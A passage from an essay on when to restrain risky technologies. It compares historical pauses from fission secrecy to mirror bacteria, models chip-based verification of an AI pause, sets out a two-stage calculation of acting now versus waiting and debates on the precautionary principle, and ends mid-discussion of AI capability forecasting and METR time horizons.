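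| Misuse of GPT-2, 2019 | Yes, but from later models | Too early | Cheap, but others could copy the model |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Unresolved | None given for the worst dangers | Disputed, and nobody adopted it |
| AI help with biological weapons, 2023 | Unresolved | Unresolved | Safeguards from 2025, value unclear |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but many organisations neglected it |

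If the danger is not real, any benefit from acting on it is accidental, as it mostly was with recombinant DNA. The best protection against this error is more research on how the harm would come about. Sometimes a single experiment is enough, as Szilard's search for neutrons from fission could have been.

Errors about when a danger will arrive need a different response. People who act too early may find that nobody is listening by the time it does, and those who act too late may find that the experiment has already been done, as the NIH's advisers did with bird flu. It helps to tie action to an observable precursor instead of a year. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared machine-written propaganda, but it would have been more useful to turn that fear into a list of things to watch for in later models.

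Better forecasting does little to stop people from choosing the wrong remedy. Anthropic's early safety policies were based on the idea that a company could pause once its systems became dangerous and then persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for worldwide action to succeed. He instead expects a long period in which nobody can show that the risk is low or convince most people that it is high. A company that paused alone during that period would mostly seem to be "crying wolf". Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, but the company's experience with biological risk fits his description.

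### Would a pause in 2023 have come too early?

The argument over the 2023 letter involves the same disagreement about remedies. In *We're Not Ready* (October 2023), Karnofsky warned that AI capable of transforming the world could arrive soon and that people were not ready for it. But he was promoting conditional promises, under which companies would stop only if their systems reached a dangerous level without adequate safeguards.

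Anthropic had made such a promise, but the third version of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, no longer committed it to pausing alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company's main reason was that it would fall behind less careful competitors. In the online discussion of the change, a defender of conditional promises argued that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the level of danger set out in the original policy. A pause in 2023 would have prevented very little harm, because the systems of the time posed almost no risk of catastrophe, and it would have kept researchers from studying more capable systems and learning how they go wrong. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* had similarly argued that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas only on models like GPT-4 or weaker.

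The defender's point about danger looks right in hindsight. The point about research is weaker against the letter's six-month pause than against a long one, because six months would only have delayed the study of stronger models. The more important question is whether a pause in 2023 would have made a later one harder. If people will tolerate only so much delay, it makes sense to save it for the most dangerous period. An early pause might also have convinced them that pausing was pointless.

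Critics of the conditional approach think instead that restraint gets easier with practice. One wrote in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a short pause would not have been useful on its own but would have made later pauses much more likely. This critic would once have chosen to stop at about the level of capability now expected in early 2027, but had come to favour stopping as soon as possible because the world was nowhere near arranging a pause within a year. Another participant conceded that the critic's view of such company policies had held up better than their own.

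Collingridge's point about entrenchment supports the critic on timing. The older cases also partly support the critic, since Breit's review of physics papers in 1940 accustomed scientists to secrecy that lasted long after the war. But Breit had created a committee with daily work to do, whereas influenza researchers who simply stopped work in 2012 later resumed it, and the next pause came only after accidents had alarmed the government.

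The two sides of the 2026 argument also agreed that no one could have arranged a sudden worldwide pause in 2023, which limits what either can claim. The defender added that campaigns for an immediate pause had achieved nothing, while testing for dangerous capabilities had changed how companies behaved and had become part of some laws. The critic replied that too few people had tried to persuade governments directly, because so much of the available talent had gone into tests and company policies.

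A six-month pause on new training would probably have done little for safety in itself. It could have been worthwhile if governments had used the time to work out how to check that every laboratory had stopped, because Hassabis and Amodei were still asking for such checks in 2026.

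## What separates the early efforts that worked from those that failed?

In 2026, some heads of AI companies said they would slow down if others did. Frédéric Joliot had the same worry about others in 1939, when he refused to withhold his results partly because he expected someone else to publish. In 1940, American physicists began keeping such results out of print, and they continued for the rest of the war.

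### What earlier comparisons found

Several researchers have studied cases like these to find out what makes restraint possible. Grace ends her study of Asilomar with eleven factors that participants or observers thought had mattered. They include the small size of the field, cooperation from funders, and scientists' fear of lawsuits and legislation. Others came from Berg, who thought it helped that the meeting covered the science as well as the risks, which kept people engaged, and that many reporters attended, so nobody could call it secretive.

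Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for efforts by scientists or companies to limit a technology with little help from government. Of 20 leads, six seemed similar enough to AI and well enough documented to compare. Such efforts were more likely where the danger was prominent, the government looked ready to step in, the field was small, and gatekeepers (such as journals) and eminent scientists supported them. The two most successful were the physicists' secrecy of 1939–40 and Asilomar, which had nearly all of these advantages.

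Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, examined a wider range of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He looked for technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, and later put the number of candidates at about 160, many of which still needed proper investigation. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Some projects looked unworkable or too expensive, and bureaucratic infighting ended others. In a few cases, the people in charge seem to have stopped because of the risks, a treaty or public pressure.

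AI Impacts set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the first three cases: solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them.

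### The cases side by side

The table rates ten efforts on eight conditions, and the ratings are rough judgements. "Yes" means the condition favoured restraint. The last column records only whether people complied, because it is much harder to know whether a rule changed the outcome.

| Effort | Few actors | Chokepoint | Leading practitioners in charge | Specific danger | Low cost | Visible breaches | Weak rivalry | End date or exit test | Did people comply? |
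|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Breit's committee, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Apparently |
| Geoengineering decision, 2010 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Untested at scale |
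| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Norm against edited babies, 2015 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Until 2018 |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | So far |

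### Who has to agree

A small field can reach agreement quickly, and the recombinant DNA moratorium is the best example. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the same agreement would be harder to reach today, with more scientists and stronger commercial pressure. But the secrecy pact of 1939 involved even fewer laboratories, and one refusal was enough to end it. A field's size also depends on how many people could do the work, not how many are at the meeting. Hundreds of fertility clinics could have implanted an edited embryo, and one was enough for restraint to fail.

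Breit's committee is the best example of how a chokepoint helps, because Breit needed to persuade only the editors of physics journals, whereas Szilard had to persuade physicists one by one. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb project, calls the arrangement "very successful" and stresses that it was purely voluntary. It also mentions that there were soon few papers to review because most physicists had gone into war work, so the committee does not deserve all the credit for keeping research out of print.

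Funders can be just as effective. When 40 influenza researchers declared the bird flu pause over in January 2013, Yoshihiro Kawaoka wanted to resume his experiments but could not, because the US government, which paid for his work, had not finished deciding what it would fund (WGBH, *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research*, 2013). Customers can also exert control. Loke describes how large drug companies pressed synthetic DNA makers to screen their orders, in a market where four firms had 80% of sales.

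The ban on blinding lasers counts against this condition, because it seems to have held even though many countries can build a laser and no single supplier could stop them.

It also matters who asks for restraint. The request to Joliot came from two refugees he had little reason to trust, while the 1974 moratorium letter came from some of the world's best-known molecular biologists. Watson soon turned against the pause and it still held, so they did not need to be unanimous. The counterexample is the funding pause of 2014, which the government imposed on a field whose leading researchers mostly wanted to carry on.

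One drawback of putting practitioners in charge is that they may underestimate the danger of their own work. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's might not be. Even Robert Pollack, who raised the first alarm, said he would probably have explained away the danger if the work had been his. So leading scientists are good at getting others to comply, but less reliable judges of what needs to stop. They can also end a field's restraint. For decades climate scientists avoided research on solar geoengineering, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

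### What they give up, and for what

Asilomar is the best support for the idea that early efforts work better when the threat is specific. The scientists there often called the danger speculative and improbable, but they could name the experiment that might cause it. Loke found the reverse in nanotechnology, where the threat stayed abstract and attempts at self-governance failed.

Yet general unease about engineering the climate was enough to end the SPICE balloon test, which would have sprayed a little water, even though nobody named a harm the test could do. AI Impacts noticed that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials often cite past disasters, such as Fukushima and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. A vague danger can stop a technology if it reminds people of a real one, although that reaction is hard to predict or steer. Naming a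 specific danger doesn't guarantee success either, since Szilard described the bomb to Joliot in specific terms and still failed to persuade him.

There is stronger evidence that early efforts worked when people had to give up little. Governments accepted the ban on blinding lasers because they could keep nearly every laser they wanted. Breit asked authors to delay publication, but his plan protected their claim to a discovery, so they gave up less than it seemed.

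Challenge trials are the hardest case for this condition. AI Impacts estimates that they might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, which would have saved many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars. Nobody ran one until several vaccines had already passed ordinary trials. AI Impacts' explanation is that ethics boards take the blame for approving a trial that goes wrong and get little credit for one that goes well. Refusing did great harm to the world but almost none to the people who refused, and the harm to the people deciding seems to be what matters.

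### Whether they can trust one another

He Jiankui hid his work with forged documents and, more seriously, the Soviet Union researched biological weapons in secret. Both cases support the view that restraint fails where people cannot see breaches. But every laboratory observed the 1974 moratorium, although nobody inspected them. Biologists may have felt little need for inspections because a result obtained during the pause would have been useless to its author until it was published. Armies and companies, however, can use a result without publishing it.

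Rivalry makes restraint harder when both sides must agree to it, but easier when one side is trying to keep something from the other. It defeated the attempts to share control of nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The plan failed, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that one group of researchers drew the lesson that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. Rivalry helped Breit's committee, which asked American physicists to withhold research from Germany and did not need Germany's agreement.

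The recombinant DNA moratorium was easier to accept because scientists promised a meeting within months, and it ended at that meeting. The bird flu pause also had an end date, but overran it by months. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) lists the purposes of the pause: to explain the benefits of the research, to describe the safety measures, and to give governments time to review their policies. None of these was meant to find out whether the work was too dangerous. The scientists resumed work only in countries that had dealt with the safety questions, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013).

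An end date is mainly useful for making agreement easier and settling in advance when to stop arguing. It does not seem necessary for compliance, since the laser ban is permanent, and it is not enough to ensure it, since no laboratory stopped even though the AI pause letter asked for only six months.

In the table, compliance is most closely associated with whether an effort had a full chokepoint and how much participants had to give up. Every effort with a full chokepoint has held, at least among the people it reached, and both efforts that would have required participants to give up a lot failed immediately. Asking participants to give up little was not enough on its own to stop He Jiankui. People complied with the two virus pauses, but only after the viruses already existed, so compliance is a modest standard.

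### How much ten cases can show

Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, so ten cases cannot separate their effects. The conditions also tend to occur together. A young technology usually has few practitioners, little money behind it and few organised defenders, and any one of these might explain why an early effort succeeded.

These cases are also famous, so they are a poor sample, just as famous warnings are. Maas thinks restraint is more common than it looks, because a weapon that a committee quietly dropped gets little attention. Loke spent only an hour or two on each lead and warns against inferring causes from a chronological account. Grace acknowledges that in her own study, the main actions at Asilomar may look effective because she chose them for their importance, already knowing how things turned out. Breit's success may be the hardest to repeat. Weart attributes it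 to the extraordinary coincidence that the most dangerous secret in science appeared just as the greatest war began.

It is also hard to tell when a rule has worked, because the absence of blinding lasers doesn't show whether armies wanted them. Three kinds of evidence help. The first is a project that already had money and a plan when it stopped, like the American laser rifle or the SCoPEx balloon. The second is work that starts again when the rule ends. Kawaoka was waiting to resume, so the pause and the funding rules were clearly holding something back. The third is a difference between places with access to the same technology. Italy banned nuclear power, while France built a great deal of it.

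By these standards, there is good evidence that the recombinant DNA moratorium and the bird flu pause mattered, fair evidence that the rule on lasers did, and no evidence that any rule on large-scale geoengineering did.

### Did anyone want the technology?

Perhaps restraint holds only where the technology was unattractive anyway. This would explain much of the table, including the cases of edited babies and mirror bacteria, for which demand was weak. Many of Maas's examples also fit. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive as well as dangerous. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol engines as more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well.

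Maas has a reply. Once a government drops a project, he argues, people tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Atomic bombs plainly work, yet most of the 31 to 38 national programmes that governments began or considered ended without one. (Some of those countries could rely on an ally's bombs.)

A rule can also make a technology unattractive. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear generating capacity cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction. Then regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build cheaply. AI Impacts reports that safety oversight has raised American construction costs tenfold. Someone who looked only at today's prices might conclude that nuclear power was always too expensive to need restraining.

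So the rival explanation is too broad, but a narrower version may still hold. The benefits of nuclear power include cleaner air, which electricity companies can't sell. Drug companies might not have sold many more vaccines if they'd had them two months sooner. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is this uncertainty about who would have gained. The cases show that people will give up large benefits to society, but they are much weaker evidence that people will give up large profits of their own.

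AI is a hard case for this reason. *Efficacy of AI Activism* argues that societies have often refused technologies despite strong incentives. But according to a reply to the essay, policymakers saw none of those technologies as uniquely important for competitiveness, and AI is more like the railways.

### Frontier AI on the same conditions

Of the ten cases, fission in the spring of 1939 most resembles frontier AI. A few organisations lead the work and compete with one another and across borders, and each has much to lose by stopping alone. The main difference is that AI has a better chokepoint than fission had.

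Only a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could therefore find the chips, move them into monitored sites and forbid training runs above a certain size. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The paper is mostly about how governments could lose this ability.

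Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Estimates cited by Barnett put the reduction at a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 of the same chips in five years at the low end of that range, or three chips in two years at the high end. A limit on chips would then need a limit on research as well, which is much harder to enforce.

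Released models weaken the chokepoint in another way. A model that needs tens of thousands of chips for training can run on a few, and the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Once a model is released, nobody can recall it or prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Restraint could still cover future models, as the mirror life ban covers organisms that do not exist yet, but developers would have to avoid training dangerous models, or at least avoid releasing them.

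*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept a ban on research when they face new threats they might not be able to contain. Asilomar is a weak precedent for AI, because its most important participants worked in universities, paused for seven months, and could list the experiments they feared. AI developers would give up revenue that investors have already bet heavily on, and Barnett admits that nobody knows what abilities a model will have before someone trains it. AI also mostly lacks three of the features that Maas thinks helped countries or institutions hold back on their own: a long development period with nothing to sell, control by a single institution, and strong public aversion.

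Breaches of rules on AI would be hard to detect without new tools. AI Impacts points out that an inspector can recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Rules on AI may also need wider compliance. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so rules that most builders obey remove most of the danger, but that level of compliance would not be enough if a single AI system could threaten everyone.

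The rivalry between the United States and China makes an agreement easier in some ways and harder in others. It has only two main parties, each of which could bring its allies along, and the Cold War superpowers accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But each side would need to know that it could respond in time if the other cheated.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long that would remain true. Suppose both countries pause while the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs about 12 months to catch up, because it can learn less from a leader that has stopped. But both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the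 agreement is worth to one of the parties. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months.

| Change to the example | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do verified safety research during the pause | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed costs and benefits, so they are not a basis for planning, though the mechanism behind them is more persuasive. One proposal that Gan considers, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040. That is more than two years longer than the example allows, even with monitoring at half the cost. The example limits the length of a pause only because chips keep accumulating, so a pause that also limited chip production should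 last longer. It would also cost more, and cost is already the condition that AI meets least well.

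## How likely must a danger be before acting beats waiting?

The ten efforts compared above all asked people to give something up because of a danger that might not have been real. Someone who takes such a danger seriously can instead wait for a warning sign before acting. A short calculation shows when waiting is better.

### A two-stage calculation

Suppose a danger is real with probability p and would cause a loss L if nobody acted. The drawbacks of acting add up to c, in the same units as L. Early action prevents a share e₁ of the loss, and late action prevents a share e₂, which is usually smaller. If the danger is real, a warning sign appears in time for late action with probability s. If the danger is not real, a misleading sign appears with probability f.

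People who act now pay c whatever happens, and they prevent some of the loss if the danger is real. On average, acting now is worth:

p × e₁ × L − c

People who wait pay only if they see a sign. They see a true one with probability p × s and a misleading one with probability (1 − p) × f, and only the true one lets them prevent any loss. Waiting is therefore worth:

p × s × e₂ × L − c × (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

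Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100, and acting against it costs 1. Acting early prevents 80% of the loss, and acting late prevents 50%. A warning sign appears 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. Acting now prevents an average loss of 4 and costs 1, so it is worth 3. Waiting and acting only if the sign appears prevents an average loss of 2 and has a 13.5% chance of leading to action, so it is worth 1.865. Acting now is better, although there is a 95% chance that it will turn out to have been unnecessary.

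The table changes the example in several ways.

| Change to the example | Acting now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.865 | Act now |
| Late action works as well as early action | 3.0 | 3.065 | Wait |
| Late action works as well, but a real danger gives a sign only half the time | 3.0 | 1.88 | Act now |
| The sign is never wrong, but late action still prevents only 50% | 3.0 | 2.45 | Act now |
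| Action costs 4 | 0 | 1.46 | Wait |
| The danger has a 1% chance of being real | −0.2 | 0.293 | Wait |

The danger is equally likely and equally bad in the first four rows, but the best choice changes depending on whether late action still works and whether a sign will come in time. Even a perfect sign does not justify waiting if too little can be done by the time it appears. If late action is fully effective, waiting is the better choice only if a sign appears in at least 78% of the cases where the danger is real.

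Much of the argument over mirror bacteria is about these two quantities. Zhu expects a clear sign early enough to leave time to act, and Kalra and colleagues do not. They could therefore disagree about when to act even if they agreed on how dangerous the bacteria would be.

In the original example, acting now and waiting are equally good when the danger has about a 2.2% chance of being real. Between 1.25% and that figure, acting now is better than doing nothing, but waiting is better still. So people shouldn't take a precaution now just because it is better than doing nothing. Below about 0.25%, they shouldn't act even if they see the sign, because it would still probably be a false alarm and acting late would, on average, lose more than it saved.

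The 2.2% threshold depends on the cost of acting, and rises to about 8.4% if that cost is 4 instead of 1. Acting now is better than waiting in both cases if the danger has the 10% probability that Rabi refused to call remote, but only if the action prevents most of the loss. Secrecy about fission probably could not have done that.

The calculation assumes that acting late is no harder than acting early, whereas Collingridge expected it to get harder as people came to depend on a technology. It also assumes that people's actions don't affect when a warning sign appears, but strict rules can delay the research that would produce one, as the rules on recombinant DNA did. It leaves out the possibility that a false alarm may make people less willing to listen next time. The probabilities may also be little more than guesses. Fouchier's estimate and his critics' differed by a factor of about 40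 million.

The calculation also leaves out halfway measures, such as the 1976 proposal to make and store swine flu vaccine. Such preparations make late action more effective. In the example, raising the effectiveness of late action from 50% to 80% adds 1.2 to the value of waiting, so preparations that achieve this are worth up to 1.2 to anyone who intends to wait.

### The value of keeping a choice open

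*Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. The modern idea comes from two papers on the environment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied development that permanently destroys a natural area. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

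OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest depends on what scientists later find in it. Keeping the forest permanently is worth 320 if they find something valuable, such as genetic information, and 60 if they do not. Waiting for their findings and then clearing the forest is worth 140.

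Suppose that both findings are equally likely and that clearing the forest immediately is worth 200. Keeping it permanently is worth 190 on average, so a government that had to commit today would clear it. But a government that waited could keep the forest after a good finding and clear it after a bad one, which is worth 230 on average, so the option value is 30.

This gain exists only if people learn something by waiting. Mirror bacteria are an awkward case because the most informative experiment is the one everyone wants to prevent. The gain may also be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly.

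Option value can also favour either acting or waiting, because both the harm and the remedy may be irreversible. In the OECD's example of global warming, a government that delays avoids spending money it cannot recover, but the planet may meanwhile warm permanently. A pause on a new technology can be hard to lift, although people often assume it is reversible. The secrecy that American physicists accepted in 1940 became permanent, and the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA had no clear procedure for relaxing them.

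A rule that is hard to lift causes a larger loss than it first appears to. If the rule in the example would cause a loss of 1 when lifted promptly but 4 because it lingers, acting now no longer has any advantage over waiting, as the table shows. Setting an expiry date is one way to limit the loss, but it helps only if the rule's supporters can renew the rule when the danger still looks serious. Otherwise, the rule might expire before there is enough evidence to judge the danger.

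### Better safe than sorry?

Many laws and treaties deal with uncertain dangers through the *precautionary principle*, which has weak and strong forms. The best-known weak version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, by a group of scientists, officials and activists, is a stronger version. It calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even without full scientific proof of the cause, and places the burden of proof on the people behind an activity.

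The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but rejects the strong form. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) takes the strong form to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. For example, the strong form, read literally, forbids both research on dangerous viruses, which might cause a pandemic, and a ban on that research, which might leave people less prepared for a natural pandemic.

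Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to trust nature more than technology. They also notice dangers that come easily to mind and ignore how unlikely some of them are.

One reply is that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The legal scholar Noah Sachs defends even the strong form. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, he argues that its purpose is to make companies investigate the risks of their products before anyone is harmed, and that it does not require them to eliminate every risk. But a burden of proof is unreasonable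 if nobody can meet it, and nobody can show that a mirror bacterium would be safe for every species.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to cases where it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case. He borrows three conditions for this from the political philosopher John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and the other options could lead to something unacceptable. Gardiner also requires the feared outcomes to be realistic.

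The proposed ban on mirror bacteria fits these conditions fairly well, because hardly anyone would lose much by going without the bacteria. Sunstein objected that the conditions hold only in trivial cases, and not for climate change, where cutting emissions costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, replied that a large sum may still matter little. If people could avoid a climate catastrophe by waiting two more years for some luxuries, the cost would be a poor reason to risk the catastrophe.

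Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, thinks Gardiner has picked cases so easy that most decision rules would agree on them. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he instead proposes a consistency test, which requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution not also forbid it. Among the precautions that pass, people should prefer the cheaper ones. His example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The principle cannot justify the invasion if every version that would support it would also forbid it because of the harm the war might do.

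Steel's test answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't settle some hard cases. It works for mirror bacteria, because a rule against anything that might wipe out many species forbids creating them but allows banning them. A rule against anything that might badly disrupt the climate, however, would forbid solar geoengineering and could also forbid refusing to use it while the planet keeps warming. People then have to compare how likely and how severe the two dangers are, which is the purpose of a calculation like the one above.

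The philosopher Lara Buchak shows how to make that comparison more cautious without considering only the worst case. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she argues that people may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. In one of her examples, a cautious person squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. A 95% chance of safety then counts as about 90%, so a 5% chance of disaster counts as nearly 10%. In the two-stage example, this rule lowers the break-even probability from 2.2% to about 1%.

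Buchak thinks policies affecting future people should be about as cautious as the most cautious reasonable person would be, because nobody can ask those people how much risk they would accept. She still weighs the downsides of a precaution, so her approach seems a better guide to hard choices than any form of the precautionary principle that ignores them.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The calculation gives strange results when the loss is large enough. With a loss of a trillion instead of 100, it favours paying 1 to avert a danger with a one-in-a-billion chance of being real. Anyone could then justify almost any precaution by describing a big enough disaster.

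Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2007 and Nick Bostrom in 2009. A stranger threatens an astronomical punishment unless the victim hands over money. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the punishment is so large that paying still looks better on average.

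Finding a rule that avoids this result is surprisingly hard. Suppose someone starts with a sure benefit and repeatedly trades what they have for 99% of the chance of a vastly larger benefit. Each trade may seem good, but after a thousand of them the person has about one chance in 23,000 of getting anything. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, requiring people to give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a huge one. It may be timid, allowing them to pass up an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

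Many writers on precaution require a danger to be plausible before it can justify acting. Hopster lists several names for this condition, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". The condition rules out the mugger's threat, which has no known mechanism. Steel points out that the conflict Sunstein identified remains, because the harm from a precaution may be plausible too.

A very low estimate should not be taken at face value either, because the argument behind it may be wrong. *Probing the improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) illustrates this with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then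 about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Fouchier's figure of one infection in 33 billion years has the same weakness.

This is a reason to distrust tiny probability estimates, whichever side offers them. It does not allow someone to pick 1% without evidence and then justify acting by the size of the disaster. These puzzles do not arise for dangers with a known mechanism and a probability of a few per cent, as in the two-stage example, and ordinary averages are a reasonable guide there.

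### Which work to do first

People who decide to wait can still do useful work in the meantime. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival are best done early.

Ord's main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early work on a specific solution may address the wrong problem. Someone else might have done the work anyway, or found it easier with tools developed later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

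Other work is more valuable early because its benefits last or grow. Ord's examples include working out which dangers deserve attention, training people, raising money and persuading others to join. He suggests that an hour of recruitment at the start might produce a hundred hours of work later. Poor foresight also matters less when building up money and political influence, because people can redirect them when the danger becomes clearer. One reason to start direct research early is that some problems have to be solved in a long series of steps, which adding more people later cannot speed up much. Ord was least sure of this point.

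Szilard's 1934 patent was nearly useless as specific work, but it helped prepare him for the news of fission.

Ord's figures are rough guesses, and his advice depends on how far away the danger is. He was writing about dangers decades away, and cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If a danger is only a few years away, a new movement has little time to grow and the danger is easier to see, which weakens both of his main reasons for putting off specific research.

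He also made an exception for early research that helps show whether a danger is credible or which part of it matters most. In the two-stage calculation, such research makes a true warning sign more likely and a misleading one less likely. It is most useful when the choice between acting now and waiting is close, and of little use when acting late would fail even after a perfect warning.

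## What evidence shows that a dangerous AI capability is approaching?

In the two-stage calculation, waiting makes sense only if a warning sign appears early enough and is seldom wrong. For AI, the signs range from arguments about machines nobody has built to incidents in which AI systems have already broken into someone's computers. The signs furthest from the feared harm give the most time to act, but linking them to that harm requires more assumptions.

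### Arguments and forecasts

A theoretical argument can show that a danger is possible long before there is anything to measure, as Turing's did in 1951, but it rarely shows when the danger will arrive. Experts have tried to forecast the timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey on when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

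Even if the forecast is right, these dates are a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous. A system does not need to outperform accountants and lawyers to help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers.

Panellists in the same survey also made a forecast that was easier to check. They predicted how long a software task the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, only slightly less than the panel had expected from nearly eight months of progress.

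### Trends

That measurement came from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, unless another success rate is given. Length means how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long it takes the AI.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR calculated it on a set of 228 software tasks. METR paid engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. It lacked enough valid attempts for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. It then ran each AI model on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to the results:

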